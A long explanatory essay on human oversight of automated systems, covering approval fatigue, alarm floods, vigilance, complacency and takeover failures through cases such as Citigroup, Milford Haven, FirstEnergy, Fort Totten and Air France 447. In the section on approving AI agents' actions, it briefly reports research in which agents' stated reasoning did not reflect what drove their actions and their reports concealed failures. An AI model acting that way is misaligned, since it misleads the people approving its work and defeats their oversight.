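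False alarms cause this kind of distrust. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* tested student pilots on a tracking task similar to flight control while an alerting display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the share of false alerts rose, the pilots complied less and did better on the tracking task, so ignoring an unreliable alert was a reasonable way to protect the main task. But people may also ignore a true alert because it looks the same as a false one, as it probably did to the Citigroup trader.

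A stricter approval screen can therefore make matters worse, because each irrelevant warning it adds gives people another reason to dismiss the next one. Telling operators to trust the optimiser less does not help with those who already leave it off.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who never thought of themselves as operators now have to approve the actions of AI agents. An agent writing software, for example, may ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users must then try to finish their own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. As the requests repeat, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

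An agent also produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other programs faster than a person can review them. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. A user who approves an action because the agent's explanation sounds sensible has no independent check on it, like the furnace operator who checks a proposal against a forecast from the same faulty sensor.

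Experienced software developers also look for short cuts when approving an agent's work. They assume that the agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Tests are the better short cut, at least when somebody other than the agent wrote them, because a plan is written before the work starts and the agent may not follow it.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that training could create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If they count a tired user's click as a sign that an action was acceptable, later models could learn to propose more actions like it.

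This position paper draws on users' own accounts, studies of AI tools and decades of research on automation, but reports no new experiment. Its case that approval fatigue exists is plausible, and the Citigroup pop-up suggests that it can occur without AI. The paper does not establish how many harmful actions users let through, or how that number changes between the tenth request and the thousandth.

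A person who approves steps one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their combination, however carefully they read each request. For example, a scheduling agent in a factory might ask a planner to approve 30 moves of jobs between machines. Each move looks harmless, but together they leave an urgent order without a machine until Friday.

### Changing the approval step

One proposed remedy is to ask for fewer and larger approvals. The factory planner would approve the finished schedule, with the late order marked, instead of 30 separate moves. In the refinery example, the program could make 450 small changes by itself and send the operator the other 150. The operator would then have 192 seconds for each, enough for the three-minute check. Nobody would approve the 450, so the approach works only if whoever sorts the recommendations can tell which ones could do harm. If half of the 12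 bad recommendations are among the 450, the operator will never see those six.

Combining approvals can still fail, as the Citigroup case shows. The last box covered 291 orders in a single approval and correctly showed their total value as about US$196 billion. The trader approved them anyway, seconds after dismissing 711 warnings. Combining approvals probably helps most when the large one is rare and looks different from the routine ones. A summary that showed the intended US$58 million next to the actual total might also have been harder to miss.

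The evidence for hard blocks is stronger. At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped US$248 billion of orders within seconds, while the soft warnings stopped none. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none. London added a limit of US$4 billion eleven days after the incident and cut the limit on a single order from US$2 billion to US$250 million.

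A limit of US$4 billion is still almost 70 times the intended order. It catches absurd mistakes, but an order for ten times the right amount would pass. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also stop legitimate trades, and traders would press for exceptions. Someone also has to maintain the limits. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the incident.

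Blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. The PRA describes an incident in May 2021 in which a software bug had disabled a Citigroup control against duplicate orders. The system generated more than a million orders in one share, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. The people monitoring it received no notification because the disabled control was supposed to trigger it. Firms that rely on hard blocks therefore have to keep testing them.

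The third remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. The furnace operator would enter a temperature first, then look more closely if it differed from the program's 354°C. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions related designs called cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept a recommendation.

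Recording a judgement first takes time, so it would be impractical for 600 recommendations a shift but might suit 20. It also requires a reviewer who can form an opinion without the program, which is hard for someone who has approved its set-points for years. It would not have prevented the Citigroup trader's mistake, because the trader already had the right number, 58 million, in mind. The trader compared it with a field that, because the price was missing, only repeated what they had typed. The risk system that exposed the mistake eleven minutes later calculated the position separately.

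Gaube and colleagues recommend that people review results over days or weeks as well as single decisions. Recorded judgements would also help with this, because a manager could compare what each operator wrote down with what they then approved. An operator who abandons their own figure every time the program's differs may be deferring because the program's forecasts are better, or may have stopped judging. Laboratory results on the product would help the manager tell which.

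## Watching an automated system for faults

Unlike an operator who approves each change, a human on the loop often gets no request to respond to. The refinery's program adjusts the furnace all night, and the operator has to pick out the one adjustment, perhaps in several months, that the program shouldn't have made.

To spot faults, the operator needs to keep track of which crude oil is going through, which pumps are running and roughly what the temperature should be. They have to notice when the readings differ from what they expect, and then tell a fault from an action that is unusual but correct. If the program lowers the furnace temperature from 350°C to 340°C, an instrument may have failed, or a lighter crude that needs less heat may have arrived.

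Faults are harder to tell from unusual but correct moves when they are rare. Suppose a program makes 10,000 unusual moves a year and 10 of them are faults (invented figures). An operator who recognises 90% of the faults and wrongly suspects 5% of the correct moves will step in about 509 times, and about 500 of those interventions will be mistakes. Most people would soon learn to step in less often, and would then miss more of the real faults.

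### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that indicated German U-boats. *Workload Transition* recounts that although they were trained and motivated, they missed more and more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, he wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

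Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. The pointer jumped two steps at once 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour watch, and the observer had to report each double jump. Observers missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and over a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. A telephone message partway through the watch restored performance for a time, so the observers could evidently still see the jumps.

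The clock test is much simpler than control-room work, where people have colleagues, paperwork and several screens, so its percentages may not apply there. But the decline also appears in more realistic tasks. In one simulator experiment, people supervised a partially automated car for 40 minutes and became worse at spotting hazards as the drive went on. They also reported high workload and stress, contrary to the common idea that watching is restful.

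### Complacency

People who watch automated systems usually have other work to do, and this seems to greatly affect how well they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitored an automated system very efficiently when they had no other task, but less well when they had several. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what is apparently the same multi-task experiment.

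In a flight simulation, twenty-four adults manually tracked a target with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at a set level while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected most of them, but when it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers had told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

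For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. The group with varying reliability was detecting over 80% of the automation's misses after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

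The researchers' explanation is complacency, in which people who see a machine perform at the same level every time settle early on a view of it and check it less. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The 1992 results don't show that more reliable automation makes for worse monitoring, though people often cite this work as proof that it does. Participants with constant 87.5% reliability did about as badly as those with constant 56.25%, even though the second group had seven misses to catch in each block instead of two. The argument for an effect of reliability is mostly about incentives and practice. When the automation fails less often, a glance at the gauges is less likely to reveal a problem, and the watcher has less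 experience of what a failure looks like. The researchers thought complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities of 99% or more, but they tested nothing above 87.5%.

Even if watchers do get worse at detecting faults, a better automated system can leave fewer faults uncaught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 faults. One system handles 900, and its watcher catches 80 of the other 100, leaving 20. A better system handles 990, and its complacent watcher catches only 3 of the other 10, leaving 7. Even if that watcher caught none, only 10 would be left.

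A manager who wrongly assumed that the watcher would still catch 80% of the ten remaining faults would expect two to get through, and would plan the other safeguards for that number. Those ten faults may also be unusually bad, because designers automate the responses to faults they can foresee.

### Alarms and the Milford Haven explosion

Operators usually have alarms that sound when a reading passes a set limit, so they do not have to notice the deviation unaided. This works only if there are few enough alarms to read.

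On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff tried to keep part of the plant running. Over the next few hours, liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, a pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. In roughly the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

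*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, an unassessed modification to the plant, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve reading, but a display comparing flow into the vessel with flow out of it could have exposed the problem.

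Engineers responded with numerical targets. The British-based users' association EEMUA first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, according to the equipment maker ABB. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together the main figures for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
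|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Alarms at Milford Haven were reaching the operators at about 25 times the rate that starts a flood. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. These figures draw on the third edition of the EEMUA guide. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, was published in 2024.

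The averages can mislead. A plant may spend 1% of its time in flood, which is about seven hours a month, many times longer than the eleven minutes at Milford Haven. The limit on the worst ten minutes therefore matters most because, as the IChemE Safety Centre points out, operators hardly need alarms when the plant is stable.

### The silent alarms at FirstEnergy

A failed alarm system can be harder to notice than one that produces too many alarms. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had. The blackout that followed cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004) notes that the official investigation listed this "silent failure" among the direct causes.

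*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, reconstructs what the company's staff could have known. At 14:54 a second server failed. Computer support staff restarted the servers but did not fully test the alarm function, and they told the operators nothing. A full test could have revealed by 15:08 that the alarms were not working. A high-voltage line had tripped at 15:05 after touching a tree, and two more later tripped the same way. At 16:05:57 the loss of another major line began a cascade that the installed protection could hardly have stopped.

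The operators therefore had about an hour from the first of these line failures, which was ample time to find the failed line on other displays that still worked and consider reconnecting it by hand. But they took about an hour and a half from the software failure to suspect that they had lost their alarms. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* puts the moment at 15:41, when the control room's lights flickered, and says that it was by then too late to stabilise the grid.

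On a normal day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that period. Their absence was evidence of a fault, but it is hard to notice that something hasn't happened, and an operator can easily take a quiet screen to mean that all is well. The silence also made the operators less receptive to information from neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator, MISO, about worsening conditions. MISO might have provided a second check, but one of its monitoring tools relied on out-of-date information about which lines were in service, and another wasn't working properly.

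NERC blamed the company's neglect of the trees and the decisions behind the alarm processor's failure, including the lack of any periodic check that the alarms still worked. It refused to accept the failure itself as a cause. This seems right. A small program could have sent a test alarm every few minutes, with a separate device that sounded if the test didn't arrive. That would have found the fault without relying on anyone's vigilance.

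### The Washington Metro collision

The operator of a Washington Metro train had far less time on 22 June 2009. Her train was driving itself while she monitored it, according to the federal accident report, NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Near Fort Totten station, her train ran into the back of a stationary one, killing her and eight other people aboard her train.

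The Metro detected trains with track circuits. Equipment sends an electrical signal through a section of rail, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, so a missing signal means the section is occupied. On this section, faulty equipment produced a stray signal that looked like the real one, so the control system stopped detecting the stationary train and treated the track as clear.

At 16:56:41 the moving train received a command to stop, and it stopped about 20 seconds later. A passenger remembered the operator announcing that another train was ahead and that they would be moving shortly. At 16:57:20 the permitted speed went back up to 55 miles an hour (89 km/h), and the train accelerated. This would have looked to the operator like the normal end of a short wait.

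Investigators later repeated the approach with similar trains. They found that the operator would have had a partial view of the stationary train from 360 metres and a full view from 143 metres. At 89 km/h those distances take about 15 seconds and 6 seconds. The NTSB also simulated the braking:

| Emergency braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As soon as the train ahead is fully visible | 39 km/h |
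| 3 seconds after that | 71 km/h |
| In the accident (speed estimated from the damage) | 79 km/h |

Those results imply that the train needed roughly 175 metres to stop. To avoid the collision, the operator would have had to brake within about seven seconds of the other train coming into sight, while it was still only partly visible. In that time she would also have had to conclude that the automation was wrong, although it had stopped correctly for the same train a minute earlier. She pressed the emergency brake, but investigators could not establish how quickly she reacted.

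Other people had much longer to find the fault. According to *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, a copy of the investigators' findings posted on a railway forum, the circuit had been failing since it was worked on on 17 June, five days earlier. In 2005, two near-collisions at another station had exposed the same kind of failure. The Metro then wrote a better test, in which technicians lay a conductor across the rails at three points to imitate a train. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the new procedure, and those who checked this circuit after the June work used the old one.

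Staff at the control centre were also used to errors. A sample of their display in the NTSB report, covering the same stretch of line, shows two track sections marked as occupied when no train was on them. The NTSB concluded that managers gave such malfunctions low priority, and that this probably influenced how technicians, controllers and train operators responded to them.

After the collision, the Metro had its operators drive by hand. It did not restore automatic driving on the Red Line until December 2024, and extended it to the other lines during 2025. Driving by hand gives operators a reason to keep looking ahead, but they still relied on the track circuits for their speed limits and could see no further around the curve.

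BTW Media presents the controlled return to automatic operation as evidence that the system has changed, but the return does not yet show that automatic driving is safer. A railway that averages one fatal collision every 20 years has a 90% chance of getting through any two years without one, so a clean record since 2024 would be weak evidence of greater safety. The Metro could find out sooner by comparing counts of more common events, such as trains overrunning platforms or passing red signals, with those from the years of manual driving, and allowing for other changes since then.

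### How well the remedies work

Alarm reduction has clear targets, and plants can meet them. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, studied 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. The alarm rate measures how much operators have to read, but a low rate doesn't establish that they miss fewer faults.

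The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. An engineer can meet the recommendations by removing useful alarms along with the useless ones. A reasonable place to start is with alarms that repeat without giving operators new information.

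In Mackworth's experiments, the decline largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Doing this around the clock roughly doubles the number of watchers needed, unless they have other useful work between watches. It also seems unlikely to prevent complacency. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the constant group was already significantly worse in the second ten-minute block, before a half-hour watch would have ended.

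A third idea is to plant test faults so that watchers see more of them. Airports do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which also lets managers measure how many each screener catches. The 1992 experiment gives only qualified support for copying this elsewhere. When the number of misses per block stayed constant, people monitored no better with seven than with two, so planting test faults at a constant rate might achieve little. Varying the rate looks more promising, but the experiment varied the reliability of the automation itself rather than planting tests. Operators who can recognise a test may also respond only to tests. In a live refinery, a planted fault must do no damage if the operator misses it.

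The case for planting faults is stronger when the aim is to test the equipment. The electrical conductor placed across the rails imitates a train, and the NTSB concluded that the newer test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident. NERC thought full testing would have uncovered FirstEnergy's failed alarms almost an hour before the cascade. Both judgements were made in hindsight and neither effect was measured, but they depend on fairly simple facts about the equipment, not on how attentive someone would have been.

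Displaying an automated system's planned actions could help operators tell faults from correct but unexpected actions, which is the hardest part of watching it. A refinery's model predictive control already calculates a series of future adjustments, so a screen could show the operator that the furnace is heading for 340°C and that the program's calculations assume a lighter crude. The operator could then check which crude was arriving.

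At Fort Totten, however, showing the operator only what her train was about to do would not have helped, because she already expected it to accelerate to 55 miles an hour. She needed to see where the control system had placed the train ahead, or that it had placed no train there. She knew there was one, so with that display she could have spotted the contradiction while her own train was still stopped.

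## Taking over when the automation fails

Someone who spots a fault may then have to run the process by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this is difficult. It is mostly about process plants such as refineries, with some examples from the cockpit. Its main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

### Bainbridge's argument

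The argument rests on five premises, which need different kinds of support.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Bainbridge's support |
|---|---|---|
| Designers leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate | Observation about design | General experience, without figures |
| Manual skills fade without use | Empirical | Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level, while beginners make it swing around the target |
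| Knowledge of the process fades too, and people learn it properly only by using it | Empirical | Research on memory and on operators |
| A picture of the current state takes time to build | Empirical | Operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control |
| People have to take over when something is already wrong | Nearly true by definition | None needed |

An operator who takes over from failed automation needs more skill and less other work than average. But after months of watching the automation run, the operator is likely to be out of practice, and the fault itself adds to the work.

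The premise that manual skill fades without practice had the weakest support, because the studies behind it compared experienced operators with beginners. They didn't follow skilled operators through years of monitoring to measure any loss of skill. If the premise is right, an out-of-practice operator also has to work out whether the fault or their own clumsy correction is to blame when the furnace overshoots its new temperature.

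Automation can also hide a fault until it is large. Suppose the controller on the water tank holds the level at exactly 5 metres, and the valve can let in at most 2 cubic metres a minute. The normal outflow is 1 cubic metre a minute. A leak adds to this, growing by 0.1 cubic metres a minute every hour. For ten hours the valve opens a little further and the level doesn't move. Then the valve reaches its limit, and the level drops 30 centimetres in the next hour and 90 in the hour after. An operator who watches only the level takes over when the leak is already as big as the normal outflow. Bainbridge wanted the automation to monitor for unusual movements as well, which in this case would mean an alarm on the valve.

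Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

### Air France 447

A person taking over has to notice the alert, regain an understanding of the situation, find the cause, control the process by hand and return it to a stable condition. These steps overlap. For example, a flight crew has to keep flying the aircraft while working out what has happened.

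Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed.

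| Time after disconnection | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds (02:10:05) | Alert | An alarm sounded and one copilot took the controls |
| 11 seconds | Rebuilding the picture | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 seconds | Diagnosis | He read out messages from the display, in no clear order |
| 31 seconds | Diagnosis | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again |
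| 44 seconds | Manual control | The wings were under control and the nose was about 6 degrees up |
| 46 seconds | Recovery | A continuous stall warning began, and the pilot flying chose full thrust and raised the nose |
| 97 seconds | Recovery | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | | The aircraft hit the sea |

The first alarm got the crew's attention but gave no reason for the disconnection. The computers had detected the drop in measured speeds, but the messages on the display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. A separate alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

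Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both copilots noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages, and never at high altitude.

Meanwhile the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. Near 35,000 feet, an airliner can climb that fast only by losing speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, so the aircraft was briefly close to stable at 44 seconds.

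A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA thought the pilot flying might have feared they were going too fast. Guidance bars on his display, which had vanished and then reappeared, may also have encouraged him to hold the nose up. Later the warning became misleading. Below 60 knots (about 110 km/h) the computers rejected the measurement that triggered it, so it stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped.

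The crew had little time to recover the aircraft. A nose-down input 55 seconds after the disconnection could still have done it. A minute later, according to the BEA, only a very purposeful crew that understood the stall could perhaps have recovered. By contrast, the operators in Bainbridge's example gave themselves at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was working normally.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and generally responded no more correctly. The BEA found that they never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. But they stayed close to their flight paths, and the readings returned. With the autopilot off, the A330's remaining flight computers still held it nearly level without any pull on the stick. For half a minute, small corrections to keep the wings level would probably have been enough.

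The accident is good evidence that surprise can make a takeover fail, but weaker evidence that skills fade. Neither copilot had trained in hand-flying at high altitude, so neither had that skill to lose. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each, probably a generous estimate, he did so for less than three hours in total, under 1% of his flying time and all of it near the ground. This looks more like Bainbridge's forecast about later generations than the decay of an old skill.

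BEA also criticised the safety reasoning behind the procedure, which relied on a surprised crew first steadying the aircraft, then diagnosing the fault and looking up the right response. The crew of flight 447 did not steady the aircraft, which made the fault harder to diagnose, and their confusion made their flying worse.

### Experiments on taking over

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for when someone who has been watching automation instead of controlling the process takes over more slowly or less well. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that reaches decisions from stored rules, gave people varying amounts of help and then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide once they were on their own, and those who had kept more control tended to stay more aware. Endsley and Kiris thought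 the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively taking in information, which can happen even when they are awake and attentive.

An earlier study made intermediate levels of automation look attractive. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested more levels than that study, with 30 people doing a control task that kept changing as they worked. In their experiment, more automation went with better routine performance but had almost no relation to performance after a failure, so better routine performance didn't always come with worse performance after a failure.

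Single experiments of this size can't settle much. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, a method called meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, placing a system higher if it did more of a given function or if it also took on later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. They then calculated how these ranks correlated with people's scores. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

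| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helps while it works but hurts when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues compared this to felling trees, since taller trees fall further, and the pattern became known as the lumberjack effect. Of the nine experiments on failure, five showed worse takeovers with more automation, three showed little or no relation, and one showed the opposite.

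The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure should be treated with caution because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Onnasch's own research group. It is still plausible, given Endsley and Kiris's findings on passive processing. A refinery operator who only watches a program choose the furnace temperature may not have thought about the furnace recently, unlike one who has to choose the temperature from the program's forecast.

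The meta-analysis also found no middle level of automation that improved routine performance without adding risk when a person had to take over. Each step up seemed to add some risk, so a designer has to decide how much to accept in exchange for better routine performance.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators and did not find the trade-off. The operators did realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the whole control room.

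Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis helped write the reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). In it, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected to parts of the simulation, the measures and the results. As the title indicates, they accepted that the experiment showed no effect of the degree of automation but denied that it had properly tested the theory.

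Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a test. The theory predicts trouble when automation fails and people who depended on it have to do its work. In a laboratory, the researcher can switch the whole aid off at a chosen moment. In a power plant, an automated sequence may stall halfway while alarms, written procedures and colleagues remain available. The crew may not need to do the missing work by hand, in which case an experiment can show that the plant copes well with that failure but not much about how well people take over from automation.

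The deeper disagreement is about method. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, and doubted that anyone could deduce performance in a complex system from experimental data. If they are right, more student experiments won't help a plant designer much. But licensed operators are hard to recruit, so experiments with them tend to be small, and a null result could easily mean that the experiment missed a moderate effect.

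A better test would use professional crews and several degrees of automation, with failures that force the crews to do the automated work themselves. Until someone runs such a test on a decent scale, the trade-off is reasonably well supported for simple tasks but uncertain for control rooms. The professional pilots of Air France 447 failed badly when they had to take over, but one accident can't establish that less automation would have prepared them better.

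### Which skills fade

Bainbridge distinguished the skill of controlling a process from the knowledge needed to understand it. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested both in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use.

The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Performance on these tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered from the flight when the automation was on.

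The results suggest that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about control skills and roughly right about knowledge. But the study tested 16 pilots at only one point in their careers, so it didn't measure how much skill or knowledge any of them had lost. It also didn't reproduce the shock of flight 447. The pilots in the study could keep an aircraft on course, but that doesn't guarantee they would make gentle control inputs at 35,000 feet in the dark with alarms sounding.

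Newer evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. It is still one of the few studies to measure how well professionals work unaided before and after they got used to an aid.

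In research for Anthropic, an AI company, published in early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The developers with the assistant had learned less of a new skill rather than lost an old one. A single session is weak evidence about a career, but Bainbridge's forecast depends on this difference between people who learned before automation and people who learn with it.

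### Required manual practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some would apparently welcome it, since she knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present.

Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has fully enforced a rule that makes airline pilots practise certain tasks by hand in a simulator, including flying slowly, flying without reliable airspeed, and flying an instrument departure and arrival. Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall, and they repeat most of this training at least every two years. Since 2016 European airlines have had to give pilots recurrent training in preventing and recovering from upsets. These rules cover much of what the crew of flight 447 had never practised. FAA guidance encourages airlines to give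 pilots opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights, but no FAA rule sets a minimum number of hours.

Airline pilots don't normally fly by hand at cruising height, so ordinary flights give them little practice at it. The hand-flying they do may also exercise the wrong skills, because a pilot who steers towards guidance bars with the map on leaves most of the thinking to the computers. Casner's results suggest turning off some of the displays too, when traffic and weather allow. Refinery operators would get similar practice by writing down their own set-point before seeing the program's.

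### Simulator training with surprises

In simulator sessions, pilots usually know which emergency is coming. Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies they had trained for in an experiment published in 2013. The pilots responded well and similarly to one another when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied far more between pilots when the emergencies came unexpectedly. Passing the familiar version is therefore poor evidence that a pilot can handle an emergency on a real flight.

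Varying the training seems to help. In a small simulator experiment in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised on unpredictable, varied problems handled a new surprise better than those who had practised on predictable problems. It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts, and people in a simulator always expect something to go wrong.

Trainers can't rehearse every failure. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. A pilot who loses airspeed readings, for example, might hold a known pitch and thrust before looking for the cause. This would work for many faults, which is useful because BEA found that airspeed readings can fail in too many ways for crews to train for each one.

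### Gradual handover

A warning before the handover gives a person time to work out what is happening. In one driving-simulator experiment, researchers warned drivers either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. In both conditions, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds, but they needed longer to understand what was around them. With five seconds' warning, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

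This remedy depends on the automation detecting the problem early. It suits a self-driving car approaching roadworks marked on its map, or a refinery program whose forecasts have been drifting all afternoon. On flight 447 the speed measurements failed within seconds. A designer could still have the autopilot hold the last safe pitch and thrust for half a minute, which would have given the crew over the Atlantic time to catch up. But the autopilot would have to recognise that only the airspeed readings were wrong, and the crew would need to know that the autopilot was no longer controlling speed. Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic for failures that allow only a few seconds, and that nobody should build the process if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

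### Automation that degrades in stages

A system can also shut down some functions and keep others running. Bainbridge opposed this, arguing that gradual degradation makes failures harder to notice and that automatic systems should fail obviously.

In the A330's staged design, the computers normally prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. After the speed measurements failed, the computers switched to a reserve mode without that protection. This mode still steadied the aircraft's pitch but gave the pilot more direct control of roll, so the stick felt familiar in pitch but not in roll. The display showed the protections as lost, although some remained. One copilot announced the change, but BEA thought the pilot flying might not have grasped it and might have gone on believing that the aircraft could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

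This supports Bainbridge's objection, but an all-or-nothing design could have been worse. If the computers had given up pitch control too, a startled pilot would have had to steady the aircraft in both roll and pitch at once. Handing over control in stages did some good, though much of the harm came from how poorly the stages were described. Keeping the stages but adding a display that named the missing protection and showed how close the wing was to stalling would have answered much of the objection. The A330 did not show its pilots the angle at which the wing met the air, and BEA recommended that European and US regulators consider requiring an indicator for it.

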